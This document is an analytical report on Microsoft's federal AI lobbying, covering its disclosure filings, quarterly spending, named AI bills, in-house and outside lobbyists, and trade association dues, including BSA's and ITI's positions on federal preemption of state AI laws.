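# Microsoft's federal lobbying on AI: spending, outside firms and trade associations

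## How much does Microsoft spend on federal lobbying, and what must it disclose?

Microsoft reported spending $2.69 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026. It lobbies on artificial intelligence (AI) and many other subjects through its own employees, lobbying firms it hires, and trade associations, which companies fund with membership dues. Microsoft has also publicly called for AI regulation, and anyone who wants to compare its lobbying with those calls has to rely largely on the reports it files under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995.

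Much of the argument over AI in Congress is about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A preemptive AI law could replace differing state rules with one national rule, strict or loose. A moratorium, in this debate, would bar states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years. Congress could pass one without replacing the suspended state laws with federal rules.

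Microsoft's Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs department runs the company's lobbying and pays its trade association dues. Under a policy Microsoft restated in August 2025, a corporate vice president for US Government Affairs manages the company's involvement in American politics. That vice president reports to Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, who reports to the chief executive. A committee of the board receives formal reports twice a year.

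### Who registers, and what they file

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who works for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activity over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a call, letter, email or conversation with a "covered official" about policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and White House staff, and senior political appointees in the agencies. Lobbying activity includes these contacts and the research and planning for them.

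A company that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both must then file a quarterly report, the LD-2, with Congress within 20 days of the quarter's end. The report lists total spending (or, for an outside firm, income from the client), the general issue areas, the specific issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each area. Microsoft's report names only its own employees, so the lobbyists at its outside firms appear in those firms' reports.

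The form has no line for whether the company supported or opposed a bill, so companies on opposite sides of a moratorium could file identical text. It also does not break down spending by issue or name the officials whom the lobbyists met. An executive who occasionally meets senators but stays under the 20 percent threshold is not named, although the company must count the cost of the trip.

Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter gives a single dollar total for thirteen issue areas, including defence, immigration, tax and funding for high-speed rail in the Pacific Northwest. The computer industry area has 33 entries, one of which reads, in full, "AI Legislation". For those 33 entries, Microsoft lists both chambers of Congress and 25 executive bodies, including the Postal Service, but the form doesn't show which entries relate to which agency. The official guidance calls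 for more detail, under which filers' descriptions must be enough on their own to inform the public of the specific issue.

When a trade association lobbies, the Lobbying Disclosure Act treats it as the client, and it files its own report. It must name a member company as an affiliate only if that company contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and actively participates in planning or directing it. Paying dues, answering questionnaires and attending the annual meeting do not count as active participation. Even a member that meets both conditions usually need not be named if the association's website lists it as a member and the registration links to that page. The public record can therefore show what an association lobbied on without showing which members pushed for it.

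### What goes into the total

Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a company's lobbying total must include everything it pays to outside lobbying firms, even if those firms report the same money. The total also includes the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. The company has to ask each association for that share and count it in the quarter when it pays the dues. Microsoft's *FY24 Trade Association Memberships* lists $283,500 as the non-deductible part of that year's dues to the US Chamber of Commerce, which is the part spent on lobbying and similar activity. That is roughly an eighth of what Microsoft reports for all its lobbying in a single quarter.

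The total also includes staff time, even for employees who do not qualify as lobbyists, but excludes advertising that urges citizens to contact their representatives. Microsoft makes a good-faith estimate of the total and rounds it to the nearest $10,000. The guidance does not have the force of law, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia handles enforcement.

All of this describes Method A, the first of three accounting methods on the form, which uses the LDA's own definitions. Method B is for charities and follows the tax code's rules for them. Method C is open to for-profit companies and trade associations and follows section 162(e) of the tax code, which bars businesses from deducting lobbying costs. Unlike the LDA's definition, the tax definition includes state lobbying and grassroots campaigns, which the filer may not subtract, but it covers fewer executive branch officials.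 Two companies that lobby Washington in the same way can therefore report different totals. A filer that chooses B or C must use it for the whole calendar year.

Microsoft is not a charity, so it must use Method A or C. The better evidence, though indirect, suggests Method A. Microsoft's *Transparency in public policy advocacy* (2018) attributed the company's figures to the LDA's guidelines and charted federal and state spending separately, whereas a Method C total would have combined them. It also listed consultant fees and the advocacy share of dues among the items in Microsoft's disclosures. But it did not name a method, and a company can change methods from one year to the next. If Microsoft now uses Method C, its totals include some state and grassroots spending and overstate its federal lobbying by that amount.

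### Microsoft's quarterly totals

Quiver Quantitative and Legis1, two services that track the filings, have published most of the recent figures. The latest comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Quarter | Microsoft's reported total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | at least $2.25 million | Legis1 |
| Q1 2025 | – | |
| Q2 2025 | $2.57 million | Quiver Quantitative |
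| Q3 2025 | $2.02 million | Legis1 |
| Q4 2025 | – | |
| Q1 2026 | $2.39 million | Quiver Quantitative |
| Q2 2026 | $2.69 million | Axios |
| Q3 2026 (due 20 October 2026) | – | |

A dash marks a quarter without a confirmed figure. Legis1 calls its numbers "in-house" lobbying, which is misleading because the company's total already includes outside firms' fees under the official guidance.

The totals vary within a fairly narrow range. Spending in the second quarter of 2026 was about 5 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, put Microsoft's spending for the first half of 2026 at around $5 million, about the same as in previous years.

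Published accounts give $9.36 million as Microsoft's lobbying total for 2024 and also for 2025. The figure is consistent with the quarterly numbers for 2025. Subtracting the second and third quarters leaves $4.77 million for the other two, or about $2.4 million each, which is close to what Microsoft reported for early 2026. But the figure is also plausible for 2024, because it would average $2.34 million a quarter and Microsoft reported a similar amount for the last quarter of that year. Confirming either total would require adding up the four quarterly reports for that year.

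### Why published figures disagree

Counts of Microsoft's lobbying spending can differ even for a single quarter. Microsoft reported spending $2.39 million from January to March 2026 and $2.69 million from April to June. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns on money in politics, put the figures at $2.6 million and about $3 million. Its half-year total of about $5.6 million is roughly half a million dollars more than the $5.08 million Microsoft reported.

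Rounding might explain the second-quarter figure, since $2.69 million is "about $3 million" to the nearest million, but it can't explain the first-quarter one. A second possibility is double counting. Outside firms report their fees from Microsoft, and Microsoft includes the same fees in its own total, so adding all the reports together counts that money twice. A third possibility is that the count includes subsidiaries. Under the LDA, a parent company and a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity each assess their own lobbying and normally file their own reports, so a group-wide count can exceed the parent's figure without any double counting. Microsoft owns several businesses large enough to have their own interests in Washington, such as LinkedIn, GitHub and the games publisher Activision Blizzard.

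The figures for other companies suggest that Issue One is not adding outside firms' fees on top. If it were, its numbers should be too high for nearly everyone, because the big technology companies share many hired lobbyists. But its second-quarter figures for Meta (nearly $6 million), OpenAI ($1.2 million) and Anthropic ($1.97 million) all match those in Axios. The large gap is at Alphabet, Google's parent, which Issue One has at $5.3 million, against $3.57 million for Google. Fortune (2026), using Issue One's data, had Alphabet at $4.13 million for the first quarter and explained that Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) had Google alone at $2.9 million.

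So subsidiaries are the likelier explanation for Microsoft too. This is an inference from the pattern, and LD-2 reports from Microsoft's subsidiaries for those two quarters would confirm or refute it. The company's own total is safer for comparing Microsoft's spending with its past spending, but a comparison with Alphabet needs group totals for both companies.

Other published totals may count some spending twice. Legis1 attributes more than 1,800 lobbying disclosures and more than $284 million in spending to Microsoft since 2003. Microsoft files one LD-2 a quarter, so the 1,800 must include outside firms' reports, and the dollar figure may well count their fees twice. Combined industry totals carry a similar risk. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) reached $20 million for the first quarter by combining the spending of 11 companies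 and their trade associations. A simple sum of this kind counts the lobbying share of dues in both the member's total and the association's.

### Microsoft beside its rivals

The comparison below uses the companies' own reports. The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Company | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
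|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.4 | – |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.39 | 2.69 |
| Anthropic | – | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Microsoft is a modest spender for its size. Meta spent three times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and Apple also outspent Microsoft in the third quarter of 2025, with $2.5 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the top spenders for all of 2025 as Meta at $26.29 million, Amazon at $17.89 million and Alphabet at $13.10 million. Meta was still first in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

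The steep growth in lobbying spending is at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main business is AI models. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, as Fortune reported, while OpenAI's almost doubled. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025. Together the two companies reported $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Microsoft's $2.69 million.

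The rise continued over the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. The increase is clear, but the total is not directly comparable with the figures above. POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's totals for the same companies add up to only $4.4 million.

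No filing shows how much of Microsoft's total went on AI, because LD-2 reports do not split spending by issue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead. That figure must depend on some rule for counting reports that mention AI alongside issues such as tax and immigration, so it does not show what Microsoft spent on AI itself.

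Anthropic lobbies mostly on AI, and its second-quarter total was 73 percent of Microsoft's. If Anthropic spent all of that on AI, Microsoft outspent it on the subject only if AI took up more than 73 percent of Microsoft's lobbying budget, which also had to cover twelve other issue areas. That seems unlikely to me given Microsoft's range of business, though the filings don't rule it out.

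## Which AI bills does Microsoft lobby on, and through which lobbyists and firms?

Microsoft named four AI bills in its lobbying report for April to June 2026, which it signed on 20 July. They deal with government data, fraud, chatbots used by children, and digital copies of real people. None would regulate how companies develop or test their most capable models. The *Lobbying Report* also has broader entries, such as "AI Legislation", which could cover almost any AI bill in Congress.

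### The four named bills

The AI Ready Data Act (S. 4098) would set standards and guidelines for making the federal government's open data usable by AI systems. It reached the Senate on 16 March 2026 and went to the Commerce Committee. Microsoft lists it under copyright and patents rather than computers. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4098* (2026), a tracking page for the bill, does not show Microsoft or any other company lobbying on it, but carries a warning that its data may be late or incomplete.

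The AI Fraud Accountability Act (S. 3982) would prohibit digital impersonation of a real or imaginary person with computer-generated material, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana sponsors the Senate bill and Representative Vern Buchanan of Florida sponsors the House version. Both are Republicans.

The GUARD Act (S. 3062), as introduced in 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot providers to check users' ages. Microsoft sells a general-purpose chatbot, so the age checks could affect it directly. The company lists this bill and the fraud bill under consumer safety, along with older proposals on children's privacy and social media.

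The NO FAKES Act (S. 1367) would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Companies that make or host unauthorised replicas could be liable. Microsoft lists the bill twice, under computers and under copyright.

These bills are a small part of the AI legislation before Congress. POGO, citing the nonprofit American Action Forum, reported at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress by October 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing harms from the technology.

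### The broad entries

The report doesn't mention federal preemption of state AI laws or name any bill on the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones). This is weak evidence that Microsoft stayed out of those debates, because a lobbyist who spent the whole quarter on preemption could report the work as "AI Legislation" or "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition", both of which appear in the report.

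Other AI subjects are just as hard to find. The report does not contain the words "data center", although Microsoft is spending heavily on data centers. The closest entry is "Grid reliability, resilience and digitization", listed under environment. It also doesn't mention export controls on AI chips, which might fall under "U.S.-China Trade Relations".

In the defence area, Microsoft reports lobbying on "DoD policy and adoption of AI" and lists only one agency, the Defense Department. Readers can therefore tell which agency Microsoft contacted about AI, which they can't do with the long computer industry list. The neighbouring entries cover defence spending, cybersecurity procurement and the purchase of an augmented-reality headset system. Much of this looks like lobbying by a Pentagon supplier, and it has little to do with how Congress should regulate AI.

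### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2025 was more specific about AI in some ways. It named the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385), which would set up a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. It also listed "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute", the item closest to frontier safety in either second-quarter report. The institute was a government body that tested advanced models.

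The table compares the AI entries in four quarters. The first-quarter 2026 column uses Quiver Quantitative's copy of the report. The fourth-quarter 2025 column uses Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, which does not name the filer but matches Microsoft's wording almost line for line. That copy omits several issue areas, including defence and consumer safety, and a dash marks entries that might have appeared in those areas.

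| Entry | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including facial recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Department adoption of AI | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| NO FAKES Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CREATE AI Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| US AI Safety Institute | Yes | No | No | No |
| "AI Legislation" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "AI Fraud and Open Data" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
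| GUARD Act | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| AI Ready Data Act | No | No | No | Yes |

In its later reports, Microsoft replaced the CREATE AI Act and the AI Safety Institute with a vaguer entry, "AI Legislation", in exactly the same place. It probably made the change in the fourth quarter of 2025, since Legis1 still listed the CREATE AI Act on the company's agenda in the third. The Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, which may explain why Microsoft removed that entry but doesn't explain why it stopped naming the CREATE AI Act.

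The 2025 report also named the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The bill became law in May 2025, which would explain why Microsoft later stopped listing it. Microsoft kept a general entry on such imagery.

According to Legis1, Microsoft also lobbied in the third quarter of 2025 on the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, which appears in neither second-quarter report. Legis1 says the bill would require the Pentagon to buy cloud services from several providers. Microsoft sells cloud services to the Pentagon, so it has an obvious interest in the bill. The filing itself would be better evidence than Legis1's summary, which comes from a vendor and misnames the Undersea Cable Protection Act as the "Underscore" act.

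Microsoft carries much of its text over from one quarter to the next, sometimes after it is out of date. The July 2025 report lists the NO FAKES Act as S. 4875. That number must have come from the previous Congress, because the Senate numbers its bills in order within each two-year Congress and had only reached S. 4098 in March 2026. The 2026 report still lists the EU–US Privacy Shield, a data transfer agreement that the EU's top court struck down in 2020. An entry that has appeared for years is therefore poor evidence of what Microsoft's lobbyists discussed that quarter. Additions and deletions are more informative, because someone had to edit the text.

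Microsoft's main new AI lobbying interests in 2026 appear to be chatbots and children, AI fraud, and government data. The entry "AI Fraud and Open Data" appeared in the fourth quarter of 2025, before the AI Ready Data Act was introduced. Microsoft may have been discussing the idea with Senate offices by then, though "open data" had long been part of another entry about government technology.

The education entries in Microsoft's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 cover computer science, other technical subjects and cybersecurity skills. None of them mentions AI, although Axios' *AI+ Government* included AI in education among the company's priorities for that quarter.

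### Which side was Microsoft on?

According to press reports in late 2025, Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have required makers of advanced AI chips to serve American customers before selling to China and certain other countries. This is the clearest report of a position, but Microsoft does not name the bill in its second-quarter filings. The Senate put the measure into its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Microsoft does list, so any lobbying on chip exports could be reported there or under trade with China.

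The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers of AI chips first, which would have helped Microsoft, a very large buyer. Microsoft's support for the act shows that it will back a restriction on other companies' sales, but is much weaker evidence of how it would respond to restrictions on its own models.

Microsoft's filings don't show whether it supported or opposed the NO FAKES and CREATE AI Acts, and its commercial interests don't settle the question. The NO FAKES Act could expose Microsoft to liability as a provider of generative tools and a host of content, but the company might prefer a single federal rule to many state ones. The CREATE AI Act would expand researchers' access to computing power, which Microsoft sells. That gives the company a reason to support the bill but doesn't show that it lobbied for it.

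Some trackers guess at Microsoft's position on bills. Legis1 says Microsoft backs the PREVAIL Act, a patent bill, and opposes restrictions in the Open App Markets Act, but the company's reports only name the two bills. It also describes the CREATE AI Act as a route to "unified AI governance", although that bill is about research computing. A tracker's account of Microsoft's position is best treated as interpretation unless it cites a statement by the company.

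### The in-house team

Microsoft's report for the second quarter of 2026 lists 14 in-house lobbyists, the same 13 as in the report from a year earlier plus Guillermo Godoy.

Nine of the 14 lobbyists are listed under all 13 issue areas, which range from computers and defence to immigration and high-speed rail: Anais Carmona, Frank Cavaliere, James Farrell, Godoy, Tyler Grassmeyer, Fred Humphries, Rose Laughlin, Daniel Lerner and Jonathan Schwantes. The lists therefore don't show who handles AI. The other five are listed under fewer areas: Allyson Knox under education, science and computers; Paula Boyd under telecoms and computers; Paul Caron under computers and rail; Danyelle Solomon under computers only; and Tom Roesser under tax only.

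Legis1 has traced their earlier jobs, which give a better idea of what they offer the company. Lerner worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's defence authorisation bill. Schwantes and Solomon were counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee. Cavaliere was staff director of a subcommittee of Senate Commerce, the committee that now has the AI Ready Data Act. Laughlin, who joined Microsoft's team in April 2025, held a senior post on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major bills in the House.

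### The outside firms

Outside lobbying firms' reports can include AI work that is missing from Microsoft's own report. Ernst & Young's Washington lobbying practice earned $50,000 from Microsoft in the second quarter of 2026. It lobbied both chambers on the global minimum tax and on "tax issues related to artificial intelligence". AI does not appear in Microsoft's own tax entries for the quarter. One of the firm's two lobbyists on the account, Ryan Abraham, was new to it and had been a tax counsel on the Senate Finance Committee from 2010 to 2018.

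The table lists that engagement with four others. The D&P figures come from Legis1. Congress.wiki is the source for Stewart, and its client pages also cover Polaris and Traction.

| Firm | Reported income from Microsoft | Period | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Young (Washington Council) | $50,000 | Q2 2026 | Global minimum tax, AI-related tax |
| D&P Creative Strategies | $50,000 | Q3 2025 | Tax, cybersecurity and surveillance, telecoms, immigration |
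| Stewart Strategies and Solutions | $240,000 | Four filings, no years given | Privacy, antitrust, broadband, AI, cybersecurity |
| Polaris Government Relations | About $260,000 | Six filings, no years given | Cybersecurity, privacy, AI |
| Traction Strategic | About $83,000 | Five filings, no years given | Quantum computing, AI, non-disclosure orders |

D&P has the longest documented history of the five. Microsoft has paid it $2.66 million across 69 disclosures since 2007, according to Legis1. Legis1 lists four lobbyists on the account, including a former aide to Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Jon Ossoff. But AI isn't among the four subjects it lists for D&P's work, so D&P's fees shouldn't be counted as spending on AI lobbying.

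Congress.wiki lists both a first-quarter report from Polaris and an amendment to it. If the $260,000 total for the firm counts both, it overstates what Microsoft paid.

Of these engagements, only Ernst & Young's has a confirmed fee for 2026. That fee, $50,000, is about 2 percent of the total Microsoft reported for the same quarter. Based on a count of its lobbyists for the previous year, Microsoft is almost certainly using more than one outside firm in 2026.

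### Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists

Microsoft had 63 people lobbying on AI issues in 2025, more than any other company. The count comes from *Generative Influence*, by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They searched House lobbying filings from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres, and for variants and related terms such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". They counted anyone whose reported work matched at least once in a year as an AI lobbyist for that year.

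| Organisation | AI lobbyists, 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Intuit | 51 |
| Amazon | 48 |
| Google | 45 |

Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI issues across all clients in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 group made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. About 90 percent of the group were identified by a mention of AI itself, so the broader search terms added relatively few people.

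Public Citizen's count of Microsoft's AI lobbyists also suggests that the company hired firms other than the five above for AI work in 2025. Microsoft named 13 in-house lobbyists in mid-2025, and its roster barely changed over the following year, so about 50 of the AI lobbyists worked elsewhere. Some may have worked for subsidiaries, because Public Citizen combined certain parent companies with businesses they own. Most of the rest must have worked for outside firms, but the available records for the five firms name only about a dozen people.

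The number of AI lobbyists is a poor measure of effort, however. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the people they counted lobby on many issues. They would count every lobbyist Microsoft lists under computers because of its long-standing entry there on AI and facial recognition. In the second quarter of 2025, that was 12 of its 13 in-house lobbyists. An education specialist such as Knox would count the same as someone who worked on AI bills all year. Meta had fewer AI lobbyists than Microsoft in 2025 but reported spending nearly three times as much on lobbying in the third quarter.

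A search for fixed phrases can also miss people. Public Citizen gives the example of lobbyists who write "energy infrastructure" when they are working on data centres. The filings don't show what lobbyists asked for or how much of their time they spent on AI, so Microsoft's 63 is best read as the number of people who did at least some AI work for the company. Those gaps also mean the filings can't establish that the growth in lobbyists is a reason why Congress has not acted, as Public Citizen, which wants stricter AI regulation and opposes blanket preemption, suggests.

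## Which trade associations does Microsoft pay, and what do they ask for on AI?

The US Chamber of Commerce gets the most lobbying money of any trade association on Microsoft's latest dues list. BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents business software companies, is not on that list, even though a Microsoft executive sits on its board. BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, both want Congress to pass national AI rules that override state ones, but they differ on how far the override should reach.

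### How dues become lobbying

Dues go into an association's general budget, which pays for staff, research and events as well as lobbying. Members can't deduct the part of their dues spent on lobbying, so the association estimates that share in advance and notifies them. If it spends more on lobbying than it estimated, it can add the excess to the next year's estimate or pay tax on it.

BSA's *Form 990*, its tax return for the year to September 2024, shows how much the notices can understate lobbying spending. BSA took in $15.88 million in dues and spent $2.54 million, or 16 percent of dues, on non-deductible lobbying. Its notices to members covered only $1.19 million, or 7.5 percent. After subtracting $583,500 carried over from the previous year, BSA moved the remaining excess of $769,955 into the next year's estimate.

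Microsoft asks for this figure from every association that receives $25,000 or more a year from its legal and external affairs department, and publishes the answers. If the answers come from notices like BSA's, they are estimates whose errors even out over several years, but the amount for a single year can be quite inaccurate.

### The 2024 list

Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* covers July 2023 to June 2024. It gives a range for the total dues paid to each association and an exact amount for the non-deductible part. The table shows the five largest memberships. The last column shows the non-deductible part as a share of total dues, calculated using the top and bottom of the range.

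| Association | Total dues | Non-deductible part | Possible share of dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | $500,000–$999,999 | $283,500 | 28–57% |
| ITI | $100,000–$499,000 | $81,375 | 16–81% |
| Data Center Coalition | $100,000–$499,000 | $67,500 | 14–68% |
| Clean Energy Buyers Association | $100,000–$499,000 | $15,000 | 3–15% |
| INCOMPAS | $100,000–$499,000 | $6,200 | 1–6% |

Another 15 groups received between $25,000 and $99,000 each. The non-deductible amounts for all 20 add up to about $650,000, and the Chamber accounts for 44 percent of that. The total is small compared with the roughly $9 million a year that Microsoft reports for lobbying.

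Another company's list narrows the range for Microsoft's ITI dues. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* reports that the consulting firm paid ITI $250,000 in dues, of which $43,750, or 17.5 percent, went to lobbying. At that rate, Microsoft's lobbying portion of $81,375 implies dues of exactly $465,000. Such a round number suggests that the same rate applied to both companies.

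The non-deductible amount can understate a membership's importance. Microsoft paid at least $100,000 to INCOMPAS, a telecoms and internet group that campaigned in 2025 for a moratorium on state AI laws, but only $6,200 of it counted as lobbying. The rest could still fund staff and research for a campaign. The Data Center Coalition represents Microsoft on a subject missing from Microsoft's own lobbying report.

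As of June 2026, the 2024 list was still the newest on Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page, although the company promises to update it every year. Microsoft has therefore not published the dues it paid during the 2025 fight over the moratorium.

### Why is BSA missing?

Microsoft was almost certainly a BSA member in fiscal 2024, although its 2024 dues list omits BSA. BSA's tax return for an overlapping year names Fred Humphries as a director. Humphries runs Microsoft's US Government Affairs unit, whose name is on the dues list.

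Small dues can't explain the omission. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), BSA's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists Microsoft as the only member that paid more than 10 percent of BSA's dues in the year to September 2025. The entry puts total dues at about €24.1 million, but BSA seems to have copied that number from an earlier year's tax return and replaced the dollar sign with a euro sign. The return gives $24,147,028 as programme revenue, which includes legal settlements as well as dues.

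BSA's real dues revenue was about $16 million in the year to September 2024. If it stayed near that level, Microsoft paid BSA more than $1.6 million the following year. That would be well above the top band on the 2024 list, and would mean BSA membership cost Microsoft more than Chamber membership.

Older lists did include BSA. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships* lists for FY14 and FY18 covered the whole legal department, while the heading of the FY21 list was limited to US Government Affairs. The table gives the non-deductible amounts, and a dash means the association is not on that year's list.

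| Association | FY14 (whole department) | FY18 (whole department) | FY21 (US Government Affairs) | FY24 (US Government Affairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | $1,811,328 | $44,197 | – | – |
| ITI | $62,630 | $88,603 | – | $81,375 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | $255,000 | $170,000 | $35,000 | $283,500 |
| Business Roundtable | $51,823 | – | $120,000 | – |
| TechNet | $32,000 | $38,407 | – | – |
| INCOMPAS | – | $33,289 | $16,725 | $6,200 |
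| Internet Association | – | $440,150 | $300,000 | – |

BSA is on both of the wider lists and neither of the narrower ones, which fits the change of scope. Another team might plausibly pay BSA because some of its work is closer to copyright protection than to government affairs. It pursues companies that use unlicensed software, and took about 3,200 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024.

This explanation fits other groups less well. ITI is missing from the 2021 list but appears on the 2024 list, which has the same narrow heading. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, is missing from the wide 2018 list and appears on the narrow 2021 list. It is missing from the 2024 list, although Microsoft counted it among its associations in January 2024, in the middle of that fiscal year. Microsoft may pay dues from different budgets in different years, or some memberships may lapse and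 resume.

BSA's 2018 entry lists total dues between $100,000 and $499,999, less than a third of what the German register implies for 2025. Either the dues rose steeply or the 2018 list included only part of them.

The 2024 list's scope is still the most likely reason it omits BSA, but the published documents aren't enough to confirm this. Microsoft could settle the question by saying which budget pays BSA. Under its August 2025 policy, Microsoft promises to list every association that its legal and external affairs department pays. If any part of that department pays BSA, the 2024 list doesn't meet the policy. If another part of the company pays, the list meets the policy but omits what may be Microsoft's largest membership. In either case, the share of Microsoft's BSA dues that funds lobbying belongs in the total Microsoft reports to Congress.

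### Current memberships and board seats

BSA's *Board of Directors* page still listed Humphries in June 2026. The board has 37 member companies, and its four officers come from Autodesk, Siemens, Workday and Salesforce. Microsoft has only one seat but pays far more in dues than the average member. MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* (2026) also names Microsoft as a member, along with OpenAI.

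Microsoft also has a seat on the Chamber's board, according to *Microsoft*, a LobbyMap profile that the climate lobbying watchdog InfluenceMap last updated in the second quarter of 2025. The evidence for the other groups is older or missing.

| Association | Latest evidence of membership | Microsoft board seat |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | June 2026 | Yes, Fred Humphries |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Mid-2025 | Yes |
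| ITI | Fiscal 2024 dues list | Not confirmed |
| Business Roundtable | January 2024 climate report | Not confirmed |
| TechNet | Fiscal 2018 dues list | Not confirmed |
| AI Infrastructure Coalition | None confirmed | Not confirmed |

TechNet, a network of technology executives, disappears from the list when the heading narrows, as BSA does. The narrower heading could explain TechNet's absence in 2024, so that absence is weak evidence that Microsoft left the group.

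### What BSA asks for

BSA set out its main proposal on federal preemption in *Preemption With Precision* (January 2026). The group's chief US lobbyist, Craig Albright, proposes that when Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach should override state laws on the same issue. State laws on other AI issues would stay in force. Albright says states could continue to make "important contributions" on consumer protection, fraud and the workplace.

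This is much narrower than a moratorium, because Congress could override state laws on an issue only after legislating on that issue itself. Albright also argues that tying preemption to the issues on which lawmakers can agree makes a bipartisan law easier to pass, because they disagree about how broad preemption should be.

Albright's example is the safety of frontier models. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to assess their safety, publish safety documents and report incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and planned to amend it to be closer to California's. Albright argues that these laws deal partly with national security risks, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which the federal government is often better placed to handle.

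BSA says a federal law could require developers of frontier models that pose certain risks to write a safety framework and disclose information about it. It calls these obligations "clear" and "mandatory", so it is asking for some binding regulation. The regulation would be modest, because developers would write their own frameworks and the proposal would not require them to get government permission before releasing a model.

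Albright adds a second option that could weaken the first. Congress could set voluntary disclosure standards and give companies that meet them a safe harbor from state transparency requirements. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead of the state law. How much the public lost would depend on whether the federal standard required as much disclosure as the state law did.

The meaning of "the same issue" matters just as much. BSA's outline of federal duties covers frameworks and disclosure but does not mention incident reporting, which California's law requires. If Congress left incident reporting out and courts treated frontier safety as a single issue, the federal law could remove California's requirement without replacing it. California could keep the requirement if courts treated incident reporting as a separate issue. BSA says the federal duties should generally align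 with the two state laws, which suggests a similar standard, but the proposal has no bill text to confirm this.

Most companies on BSA's board sell business software and don't develop frontier models, so the mandatory duties would have little effect on them. Microsoft and OpenAI are among the few members the duties might bind. BSA's proposal is therefore more informative about Microsoft than a typical association paper, because Microsoft, BSA's largest dues payer, could end up with obligations under it. But this doesn't show that Microsoft wrote the proposal or agrees with all of it.

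### What ITI and the Chamber ask for

ITI has asked for broader preemption than BSA, which would have Congress override state laws issue by issue. In October 2025 ITI sent the White House recommendations for a coordinated federal framework on AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*. That December its chief executive, Jason Oxman, called for a single national standard, urging President Trump and Congress to set up a "clear, preemptive national framework" for companies that build or use AI, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

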